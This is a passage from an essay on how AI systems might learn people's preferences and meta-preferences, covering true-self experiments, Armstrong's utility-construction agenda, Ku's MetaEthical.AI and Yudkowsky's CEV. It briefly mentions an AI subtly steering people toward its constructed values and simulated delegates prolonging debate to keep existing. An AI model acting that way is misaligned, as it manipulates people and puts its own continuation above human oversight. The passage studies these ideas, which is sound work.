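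Psychologists have also long claimed that an ordinary choice, without any trick, makes people like what they chose more. In the usual experiment, people rate some objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen object's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. As Johansson and colleagues explain, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the ratings can shift this way even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a person's true liking is 6 for one painting and 5 for another, but random error leads her to rate both at 5.5. She will probably choose the painting she likes more, and her next ratings will on average be 6 and 5. Chen and Risen had some people give both sets of ratings before choosing and found the same pattern, which the later choice could not have caused.

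The card trick avoids this error because the experimenter decides which face the person thinks she chose. But it relies on deception, and the choice has no consequences for her. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, controlled people's choices without deception and with real money at stake. One of their gambles paid £4.70 with a 32 percent chance and £1.50 otherwise. Some people chose between this gamble and an obviously worse one, such as the same gamble with a top prize of £4.50, so they took the original. Others were offered an obviously better alternative, so they turned the original down. Everyone then chose between the original gamble and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

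If choosing something makes people like it, those who had taken the original gambles should have picked them more often later than those who had turned them down. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, the first group picked them in 6.05 of eight later choices on average, and the second group picked them in 6.02. This is good evidence that choosing does not by itself change preferences between simple gambles.

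The experiment on gambles is less reassuring about meta-preferences, because taking the better of two gambles gives a person no evidence about herself. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people picked between options they could not really see, believing they had perceived them unconsciously. They later rated the chosen options more highly, but not when they thought a computer had made the choice. People may therefore adjust their preferences when they take a choice as evidence of what they like. If Nadia picks "I want to quit" over "I'm happy as I am", she will surely take it as evidence about herself, and the experiment on gambles doesn't show whether that would change what she wants.

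### When someone else judges what a person really wants

A doctor or a relative might try to judge what Nadia really wants, as participants' friends and partners did in Sun and Goodwin's study when they said how the participants should change. A company might also train a machine on such judgements. Experiments on the "true self", the part of someone that people regard as who she really is, suggest that these judgements depend heavily on the judge's own morals.

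Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider good than in behaviour they consider bad, so observers with different values reach different verdicts. Suppose a conservative Christian man is attracted to men but believes that acting on it would be a sin. Even without knowing which side the man himself takes, an observer who shares his belief will tend to see his true self in the belief, and one who rejects it will tend to see it in the attraction.

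According to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Lee and Feldman repeated the first study in 2025 and again found that people think moral improvement reflects the true self more than moral decline does. The effect was smaller, accounting for about 20 percent of the relevant variation in answers, compared with 39 percent in the original. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports the same tendency in three cultures that emphasise ties between people, and even among misanthropes.

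Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses these findings to question the intuition behind Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Many people think that the addict's craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by her rejection of it. Knobe compares three versions of a woman called Sandra, who rejects one of her own impulses in each:

| Sandra's impulse | Why she rejects it | What most people assign to her true self |
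|---|---|---|
| A craving for heroin | She wants a different life | Her wish to be rid of the craving |
| An aversion to heroin | She wants to fit in with friends who use it | The aversion |
| A strong desire to study subject A | She thinks she should focus on subject B | The desire to study A |

Across the three cases, people don't exclude an impulse from the true self just because the person rejects it. Knobe concludes that people assign the aversion to Sandra's true self because they think it is good, and exclude the craving because they think it is bad. In the last case, neither subject is better than the other, and people tend to side with the unreflective desire.

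The heroin cases support the point well, but Sandra's case is less clear. She stays up at night reading about subject A and writes about it in her journal, so people may be responding to how deep and lasting her interest is. They may also suspect that someone else has persuaded her to study B. A fairer test would vary only whether she endorses the desire.

Arpaly's verdict on Huck Finn fits the same pattern, although she was judging whether he deserves moral credit, not what he wanted. Asking observers what a person *values*, as Watson might suggest, would not remove the problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that people's moral views also affect their judgements about what someone values, whether she is happy and whether she has been weak-willed.

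These biases are easy to miss because people often do reject their worse desires. Suppose that in nine out of ten conflicts, a person rejects the desire observers think is worse. A machine that always picked the desire observers think is better as the one she endorsed would be right 90 percent of the time without using any information about what she endorsed. It would be wrong in every other case, including those where someone had thought carefully and disagreed with the people who trained the machine. To detect this bias, a tester could use pairs of cases like the two heroin stories, in which the person rejects a bad impulse in one and a good impulse in the other. The machine should report that she rejects the impulse in both.

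The experiments show how people judge someone else's true self. They don't show that Sandra lacks a second-order desire, that her desire is insincere, or that it should be ignored. Sun and Goodwin's survey also showed that people's wishes for themselves don't depend only on what they think is morally good, so an observer looking for the best in someone could easily pick a change that person cares less about.

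## Combining preferences and meta-preferences into one utility function

An AI that does Nadia's shopping must either order cigarettes or not, so it needs a way to weigh her craving against her wish to be rid of it. Many designs use a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. The AI then aims for outcomes with high numbers. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out in some detail how meta-preferences could help set those numbers. He started from a proof that behaviour alone cannot determine them.

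### One cigarette, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. The reward function, R, describes how much she values each action in each situation. The planner, p, is everything that turns those values into behaviour, including her reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy, π. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π.

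Suppose Nadia smokes tonight. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | How an AI would try to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | +1 | −1 | Supply cigarettes |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | Hide cigarettes |
| Smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Do nothing, since she doesn't care |

Watching Nadia for longer would not reveal her reward function. Whatever is best according to R is worst according to −R, so a rational Nadia with reward R and an anti-rational Nadia with reward −R behave identically in every situation. A planner that ignores rewards fits any reward function. This alone proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

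When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a pair into its opposite takes two minus signs, so the rational and anti-rational explanations are about equally simple. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the table need little more than a list of what Nadia does. A sensible explanation, in which she values her health but a craving distorts her choices on most evenings, must also specify how strong the distortion is and when it occurs.

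The sensible explanation is therefore probably longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step without proving it, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. An AI that guesses wrong could do great harm. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits Nadia's behaviour would make its mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

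To get any further, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasoning well. Economists commonly make one such assumption, that people choose rationally, but Gorman and Armstrong (2022) object that irrelevant changes in how options are presented can alter what people choose. People must share some better assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. But an AI that copied those assumptions might also copy the moral bias found in the true-self experiments.

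Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls with a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have guessed from his confidence that he holds the tens, and hope to flatter him by losing. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call.

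If Alice were a computer program, her code could answer the question. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50 percent. Another would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below 50 percent. But reading the code helps only if labels such as "chance of winning" mean what they seem to mean, and brains have no such labels. Working out what a brain's internal states stand for is called the symbol grounding problem.

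### Armstrong's procedure

In a research agenda published in 2019, Armstrong assumed that people's preferences consist of the judgements of better and worse in their own mental models. This is a normative assumption, and he acknowledged that nothing in nature forces anyone to make it. His procedure for building a utility function from those judgements has seven steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences. Each compares two situations along one dimension and holds everything else constant, such as being rich rather than poor.
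2. Find more of them with "one-step hypotheticals", which are brief questions about imagined situations. Most of a person's preferences aren't in her mind at any given moment.
3. Give each partial preference a weight according to how strongly she holds it.
4. Group similar preferences and generalise them to situations she has never considered. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a fear of violence and theft anywhere.
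5. Multiply each generalised preference by its weight and add the results.
6. Let her meta-preferences raise or lower the weights, then add again.
7. Let her meta-preferences about the procedure alter the procedure. Some philosophers, for example, might want higher-order preferences to count for more.

The questions in step 2 are brief because a long conversation could create the preferences it was supposed to find. The choice-blindness experiments show that this worry is reasonable. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example of a question that is too complex, which is whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic if there is a 10 percent chance that all of them would die. Most people would have to reason their way to an answer, so their answer would combine several partial preferences.

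Step 4 is difficult because "everything else constant" can mean different things in different worlds. *Toy model piece #4* compares a village, the whole Earth and a civilisation spread across the stars. A preference for more people, with everything else constant, makes sense within each world. But a village can hold only thousands of people and a star-spanning civilisation vastly more, so everything else can't be held constant across all three.

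Armstrong also found that the simple addition in step 5 fails. Suppose someone prefers D to A, A to B, and B to C, all with equal weight, and each comparison adds half a point to the winner and subtracts half a point from the loser. A and B both end up with zero, even though she prefers A to B. *Toy model piece #5* describes this kind of failure. Armstrong's replacement looks for the utilities that best fit all the comparisons. Here, 1.5 for D, 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and −1.5 for C would put every winner one point ahead. No utilities can perfectly fit a circular preference, such as the one in *Toy model piece #1* that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast.

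Armstrong wanted a utility function because he expected it to be easier to apply to new situations and less likely to change over time than a set of conflicting preferences. He aimed for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. The procedure would correct factual errors but not bad values. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI would give weight to happiness and respect instead of the relationship. But a bigot who is content to be one would get a bigoted utility function.

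### Scrolling or reading

Suppose Nadia spends her evenings scrolling on her phone when she could be reading a novel. Her preference for scrolling has a weight of 5 and her preference for reading a weight of 3. She also has a meta-preference against wanting to scroll. In the simplest version of Armstrong's rule, a meta-preference of weight m against a preference of weight w leaves it with a weight of

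max(0, w − m).

With these invented numbers, the result depends on how strong the meta-preference is:

| | Meta-preference of weight 3 | Meta-preference of weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Reading | 3 | 3 |
| What the AI helps her do | Read | Scroll |

Reading wins if the meta-preference has a weight above 2. In an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong let higher-order preferences override lower ones regardless of strength, so even a faint wish to scroll less would have been enough for reading to win. He saw reasons to weigh the two against each other instead, but did not know how.

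That post also shows why a meta-preference shouldn't always override an ordinary preference. Many people want their choice between two options not to depend on what else is available. But a polite guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. If the largest slice disappears, her slice becomes the largest, so she takes a smaller one. She has broken her own rule for a good reason, and Armstrong thinks she could have a still higher preference that puts manners above the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants usually changed their choices when they broke a similar rule, but they were choosing between gambles, where manners don't matter.

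Weighting can also give a good result in Huck Finn's case. Armstrong wrote that a weak wish to live up to some formal standard need not override strong empathy for an enemy. In the same way, Huck's feeling for Jim might outweigh his conscience, depending on how strongly he held each. If he had been more devout, the same weighting would have favored returning Jim to slavery.

Bruckner's worry about counting a reason twice also applies here. Suppose half of Nadia's meta-preference comes from thinking that scrolling takes time she could spend reading novels. Her preference for reading already covers that reason, so perhaps only the other half, 1.5, should count against scrolling. Scrolling would then keep a weight of 3.5 and outweigh reading. Armstrong's procedure needs a way to find out why a person holds a meta-preference, as well as how strongly.

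### Preferences that refer to themselves

Armstrong requires meta-preferences to be ordered so that each refers only to preferences below it. The AI can then work from the top down, finalizing each weight before it affects another. The order determines only the sequence of calculation, so a weak meta-preference near the top can still lose to a strong preference near the bottom.

Without an order, the calculation may never finish. For example, the meta-preference "ignore all simple meta-preferences" is itself simple, so an AI that obeys it must ignore it. Once the AI ignores it, nothing rules it out, so it counts again.

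A milder version may have a solution. Suppose a meta-preference starts with a weight of 4 and reduces the weight of every simple meta-preference, including itself, by its own final weight. Its final weight, w, must satisfy w = 4 − w, so it is 2. A meta-preference that increases the weight of simple ones in the same way would need w = 4 + w, which has no solution. "I want a simple moral system" could strengthen itself without limit in this way, since it is simple.

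Armstrong left such cases out of the procedure. He thought the purely logical ones were probably solvable, and worried more about people's tendency to reject values because someone else has imposed them. If an AI told people what they really prefer, many would disagree. He suggested involving people in the construction to make them more willing to accept the result. He also raised the possibility that an AI might subtly steer people towards it, but this seems likely to provoke the reaction he feared if anyone found out.

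### The sorting robot

Later in 2019 Armstrong worked through the procedure for an imaginary robot that takes "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) off a conveyor belt and puts them in bins. The robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to a cube on the floor, and a cube on the floor to one in the egg bin. It has similar but weaker preferences about eggs. It also dislikes seeing either object move along the belt towards the exit. The robot's answers vary a little with how a question is worded, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation.

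The first attempt at a utility function gives sensible values for the bins but strange ones for the belt. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor, so nothing connects the two, and the method gives both groups the same average value. As a result, an egg that has just arrived on the belt scores higher than an egg on the floor, although the robot has never preferred it.

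Armstrong then adds two meta-preferences. The first is that only preferences involving the bins should matter, and it is strong enough to reduce the belt preferences to zero, which removes the strange values. The second is that cubes and eggs should matter equally. To use invented numbers, if sorting cubes has a weight of 10 and sorting eggs has a weight of 8, a meta-preference of weight 0.5 changes them to 9.5 and 8.5. It would need a weight of 1 to make them equal.

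A further meta-preference, about the method itself, is for the AI to trust variable answers less by subtracting each preference's standard deviation from its weight. Armstrong combines the resulting utility function with the one from his standard method. How much the change matters depends on the weight he gives to the standard method, which the robot does not choose. If a designer made that weight large enough, a person's views about how to interpret her preferences would have almost no effect.

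The robot can also be wrong about its own preferences. Before working beside a second robot, it reports that it doesn't mind which of them sorts an object. But partway through, it wants to catch up if it has fallen behind. If it has a meta-preference for following its later, better-informed preferences, the procedure uses those, much as Railton's advisor would.

The example shows that the arithmetic can work and that meta-preferences can remove an error, though here the robot happened to have the right meta-preference. It doesn't show that anyone could obtain the inputs from a person. Armstrong invented the robot's preferences and weights because he could not find a suitable existing system, and he assumed that machine learning would do the grouping correctly.

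### Can anyone find the preferences?

Critics of the agenda pointed out that nobody knows how to read partial preferences from a brain. Even with a perfect scan, researchers would still have to work out whose preference they had found. When Nadia imagines her contented neighbour enjoying a cigarette, her brain presumably contains a model in which smoking is good, but that model is her idea of *his* preference.

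Armstrong conceded that direct brain-reading was close to science fiction, but argued that his definition was still useful because it explains when practical methods fail. A person's statements, for instance, are good evidence when they match her mental model and bad evidence when she has a reason to lie. An AI could therefore trust what Nadia tells a friend about her smoking more than what she tells an insurance company. This approach handles lying well, but it is less helpful when Nadia has no settled view until someone asks.

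Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, thought the difficulty was in generalising preferences. He values positive conscious experiences, but to apply this preference everywhere, an AI would have to decide which physical systems have such experiences. He could not do that himself, and he doubted that standard machine learning could. He suggested that because people seem to extend such concepts by doing philosophy, an AI might have to learn to do philosophy too. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, but he saw the task as part of the symbol grounding problem.

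Dai also worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that acting on them could lock in bad values before anyone had worked out better ones. Armstrong replied that he would give such people's ordinary preferences more weight than their meta-preferences. That may well produce better results, but the weighting comes from the designer's moral judgement about whose meta-preferences to trust, not from what those people want.

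Charlie Steiner, who studies value learning, objected more fundamentally that people are collections of atoms, and that preferences appear only when someone describes those atoms at a suitable level of detail. On this view, once designers have chosen a model of Nadia and a procedure for learning her values, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check its answer against, and the best it can do is model people as they want to be modelled.

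Armstrong could accept much of this, since he described the utility function as something to construct rather than discover. But Steiner's standard is itself a meta-preference about interpretation. An AI would already need a model of Nadia to learn how she wants others to model her. Researchers could still check whether different reasonable models give similar answers, and whether Nadia objects to them.

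Steiner's *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* adds two practical criticisms, one of which is that the procedure has too many hand-designed parts. Image-recognition researchers spent years designing such parts, and then large models with more computing power did better without them. A reader of Armstrong's *Ultra-simplified research agenda* made a similar point about recognising cats, which people also do without being able to explain how. Armstrong accepted that the same methods might learn how people understand one another, given the right data, but he did not think they would settle what people want where their preferences are undefined.

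Steiner's other criticism is that people are unreliable judges of how to combine their preferences, and often recommend rules that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's follow-up supports this, since people also changed their choices to fit an absurd rule. An AI that treated every such change as a considered meta-preference about how to combine preferences could adopt that rule.

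### June Ku's alternative

June Ku took a different approach in 2019 with MetaEthical.AI, a proposal written as computer code. Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. Ku aims to state exactly what an AI should compute and leave engineers to work out how to approximate it.

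According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the program would first find the decision algorithm that best describes each brain. That algorithm includes a first-order utility function about what to do and a higher-order one about what to value and how to decide. The program would then simulate how each person might develop. A possible future self would count for more if it was likely, if it better met the person's own higher-order standards, and if it remained recognisably the same person. Finally, a "social welfare function" would find a compromise between everyone's resulting values.

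Ku avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by matching the decision algorithm to what happens inside the brain and by favouring descriptions in which the person is rational. Favouring rational descriptions rules out the one in which Nadia always does what she values least. But it is another normative assumption, and it could lead the program to misclassify some of her habits as preferences.

The two proposals differ most in how much authority they give to first-order preferences. Armstrong compares the strength of Nadia's wish to scroll with the strength of her objection to it, which is closer to ordinary compromise. Ku, who is closer to the early Frankfurt, thinks first-order preferences matter little unless they pass the standards people implicitly use when they reflect. The strength of Nadia's wish would then matter only if her own standards for deciding give it a role.

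Ku also wants to exclude "distortions", which are changes in a person's values that don't come from following her own higher-order standards. If Nadia thinks good information should change her mind, a doctor's facts could legitimately change her values, but a change caused by hidden messages in her videos would be a distortion. One reader objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku's definition resolves this in principle by using each person's own standards, but the program would have to know those standards well enough to tell which changes come from them. The order of the cases affected the verdicts of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers, who probably didn't want it to.

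Another reader found a technical gap in Ku's program, which initially only ranked outcomes from best to worst. If Nadia ranks running first, reading second, and scrolling third, her ranking doesn't show whether she would rather read for certain or take an even chance of running or scrolling. Ku agreed that the rankings should cover gambles as well as outcomes.

In the discussion of *25 min talk on MetaEthical.AI with questions from Stuart*, a critic questioned whether a brain contains enough information to reveal what someone wants. A thermostat has the same spring and switch whether it controls a heater or an air conditioner, so its goal depends partly on what is outside it. Ku replied that people can refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes their sensations. This may work for people, but the program then depends on interpreting that reasoning correctly.

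Nobody can run the program on a real brain. Ku said that about 42 percent of its procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. Armstrong's method is vaguer, but researchers could try a rough version of it with a questionnaire.

### What researchers could supply today

Existing methods provide some of the inputs for Armstrong's procedure:

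| Input | Best available evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial preferences | Short questions about one difference at a time | The question may produce the preference |
| Their weights | Ratings and prices | Ratings and choices often agree only weakly |
| Meta-preferences about one's own wants | Ideal ratings, goals for personality change, precommitment | They measure related but different attitudes |
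| The weights of those meta-preferences | Payments to avoid having a choice | People may pay by mistake, or to avoid guilt |
| Meta-preferences about method | Experiments in which people choose rules for their own decisions | People often break the rules they choose |

The most important thing missing is a common scale for preferences and meta-preferences. An ideal rating measures how far Nadia's attitude is from the one she would like, but not how much she wants to change it, and someone could want a large change only slightly. Roy-Chowdhury's participants put a price on avoiding a choice, which could in principle be compared with the price they put on having the tempting option. But such decisions can be misleading, as they were for the gym members who accepted opposite contracts.

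Even modest measurement errors could change the AI's recommendation. In the scrolling example with a meta-preference of weight 3, reading scores only 1 point higher than scrolling. If researchers measured each of the three weights with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, the margin's error would have a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. The AI would then recommend scrolling about 28 percent of the time. It would be sensible for the AI to ask Nadia again when the margin is small.

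Armstrong published on the agenda until at least April 2021, then concentrated on extending human concepts and values to new situations. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. In *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong argued that extending concepts and values in this way was necessary and almost sufficient for making AI safe. A reader complained that the announcement never explained why this had become possible. The new work developed the step of generalising preferences but left open how much a meta-preference should count.

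Generalising has since become much easier. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand human values. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer. A current language model can easily infer that someone who fears muggers in an alley would also fear them in a car park. But learning how people use the word "conscious" does not by itself give it a better answer than Dai's to the question of which physical systems are conscious. And it may correctly infer that Nadia disapproves of her scrolling, but its developers must still decide how strong her disapproval has to be before it stops recommending another video.

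## Acting on what people would want after idealised reflection

Armstrong's procedure starts from Nadia's current preferences and stays close to them. A more ambitious approach is to work out what she would want if she had learned and thought a great deal more, and act on that. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed the best-known version, called CEV, as the goal of an AI far more powerful than its makers.

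Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. CEV also has to cover a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked how he would like a powerful AI to behave. He would need years of education to answer, he might become any of several quite different people along the way, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

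### The conditions in the 2004 text

Yudkowsky described CEV as what humanity would wish under four conditions. Each depends on facts about people:

| Condition | Yudkowsky's illustration | What the AI must know about a person |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred asks for the wrong box | Which of her wants rest on beliefs, and how they would change if the beliefs did |
| "thought faster" | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler way with another week's thought | How her preferences change as she thinks for longer |
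| "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred wants to kill Steve, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody | Which of her own desires and traits she wants to change |
| "had grown up farther together" | A person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently | How other people would influence her |

Nadia already knows that smoking is dangerous, so knowing more may change little for her. Thinking for longer may not change much either. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) studied people making decisions in which good evidence competed with less reliable social information. More reflective people looked for more information, but their reflectiveness did not predict what they then decided. The study compared different people on a brief task, so it can't show what an extra year of thought would do to one person. It suggests that thinking may matter largely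 through what it leads people to find out.

The third condition is a second-order preference. Yudkowsky wrote that people "may want things we don't want to want", and his example shows how much an AI would need to know to act on this. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he actually hates Steve, although he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope would grow stronger even after he learned that such beings are a myth, and that he would be horrified at having wanted to kill if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition only after the AI has established all this. By the same standard, Nadia's wish to be rid of her craving would count only if she would still have it when better informed.

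The fourth condition includes the influence of friends, arguments and culture, but not all of it. Yudkowsky expected that CEV might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. Someone has to decide which ones to leave out, and Nadia's own views on this are preferences about how her preferences may change.

The rest of the definition covers when to act and who chooses the method. The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it leaves options open where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI would work out whether Fred wants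 a particular desire to count before working out what his remaining desires favour. Finally, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the whole procedure to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far an AI should trust an extrapolation, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is today. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if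 she got it but would complain if she didn't.

Nadia's wish to quit is a short distance from what she says now. A prediction of what she would think about having children after a thousand years of reflection probably has a large spread. If she would resent both being helped to quit and not being helped, her volition is muddled.

All three measures weaken the case for bringing something about more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

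He set a stricter limit for people who help each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of running others' lives for their own good.

Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky stopped thinking that rules requiring broad agreement necessarily belonged in the first version. He worried that they would make it too hard to replace a poor procedure with a better one. He intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that only has to be good enough to find out what people would want in its place.

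His later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes extrapolation as giving people more knowledge, more arguments to consider, and more self-knowledge and self-control. It concedes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. More computing power does not answer this question, which Frankfurt also raised.

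Yudkowsky also became more cautious about when to use CEV. He thought it was far too difficult a goal for the first powerful AI, which should do some limited task instead. He was less worried that people's wishes might conflict. If people agree about not dying but disagree about pizza toppings, he thought the AI should keep them alive and not intervene on toppings. If a calculation showed no agreement even about staying alive, he would suspect an error in the calculation. But he thought it would be dangerous for a project to keep redefining CEV until the answer looked right, because the version it accepted might just be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

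A related problem is whether people should look at the system's answer before it is acted on. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system and looked at the future it proposed, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and overruled it. But without looking, they might have missed a fatal mistake. One of Yudkowsky's suggestions is to let a single person see the result and only approve or reject it.

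### From psychology to ideal preferences

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) make the main case for using findings about people. They imagine an all-powerful, completely literal genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles someone gives it. No moral theory yet devised seems safe to give the genie. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

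People also can't just write down what they value, because they don't know their own motives well. But they do have views about their desires. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury, and wishes he did. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that a powerful AI should aim for the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had acquired them in ways they approve of.

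They expect this to allow for moral progress and to remove some contradictions. It might also make people's values simpler and more alike. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may move closer together.

The evidence supports the warning better than it supports extrapolation as a remedy. If people misreport their values, an extrapolation based on their reports starts from bad data. Knowledge can also complicate what someone wants, as learning about wine or chess can. Johnny and Abir might lose their religions and still disagree about how to raise children. Muehlhauser and Helm list as open questions how much extrapolated values would converge, whose values to extrapolate, and by what method.

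Muehlhauser also pointed to the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who gives second-order preferences a more modest role. Stanovich describes a smoker, John, who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. If John judges that this wish matters more to him than smoking, he is under more pressure to see a doctor or avoid smoky bars. If he judges that smoking matters more, the wish may fade.

Stanovich thinks no level of preference deserves to be treated as the true self, though philosophers have tended to give the highest-order preference that status. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. A plank they stand on may be rotten, as Huck's conscience was when he trusted it. On this view, the third of Yudkowsky's conditions should not automatically favour the higher preference.

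Stanovich adds that the struggle to bring different levels of preference into line can make people's ordinary choices less consistent. Some of Nadia's inconsistency may therefore be a sign that she is changing her mind, and an AI that averaged it out as random error would discard evidence of how her preferences are changing.

### A parliament of possible selves

CEV for all of humanity seems to require extrapolating individuals first, and Sobel's objections to a fully informed advisor apply to that step. Muehlhauser and Williamson replied with a model based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on moral uncertainty. In their model, an AI would simulate many versions of Nadia, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote and trade.

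Suppose six of ten delegates mildly prefer that she keep smoking at parties, while four, who have seen its consequences, strongly want her to stop. The four would lose a single vote, but they may win if they can trade their votes on other matters.

This deals with some of Sobel's worries. No delegate has to live every possible life and then recover from amnesia, and Nadia's selves at different times have a procedure for settling their disagreements. But this doesn't obviously stop delegates with wonderful lives from concluding that the actual Nadia would be better off dead. Yudkowsky thought that conclusion came from judging her life as a loss relative to their own. A delegate who correctly predicted how each improvement would feel *to her* would recommend the improvements.

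He also doubted that having lived a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A version of himself addicted to heroin would strongly favour taking it, but he did not consider that a reason to give him heroin. That is sensible, but if Nadia uses her present values to decide which of the delegates' discoveries count, she may never learn from them that those values were wrong.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also admitted that if most paths lead to madness, randomly selected delegates would mostly be mad, and that detailed simulations of people might deserve moral consideration. One reader of their proposal worried that delegates would serve their own interests, perhaps by prolonging the debate to keep existing.

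The rules for breaking a deadlock matter a great deal too. In Bostrom's version, delegates bargain in the knowledge that if they fail to agree, one of them, chosen at random, will decide everything. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg, which concerns a parliament of all humanity. Suppose 1 percent of delegates sincerely want everyone else to suffer. If the rest value an ordinary dictator's rule at +1 and a cruel one's at −100, the value to them of failing to agree is

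0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

If bargaining started from random dictatorship, everyone outside the cruel 1 percent would do slightly better to accept an outcome worth nothing to them than to let a dictator be chosen at random. The cruel 1 percent could therefore demand almost all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason to reject random dictatorship as the starting point.

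### Who chooses the conditions?

Franklin and colleagues pointed out that the conditions for good reflection are themselves meta-preferences. They cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones, so even the condition that people be calm is open to question. The system's developers must either find out which conditions people would accept or impose some.

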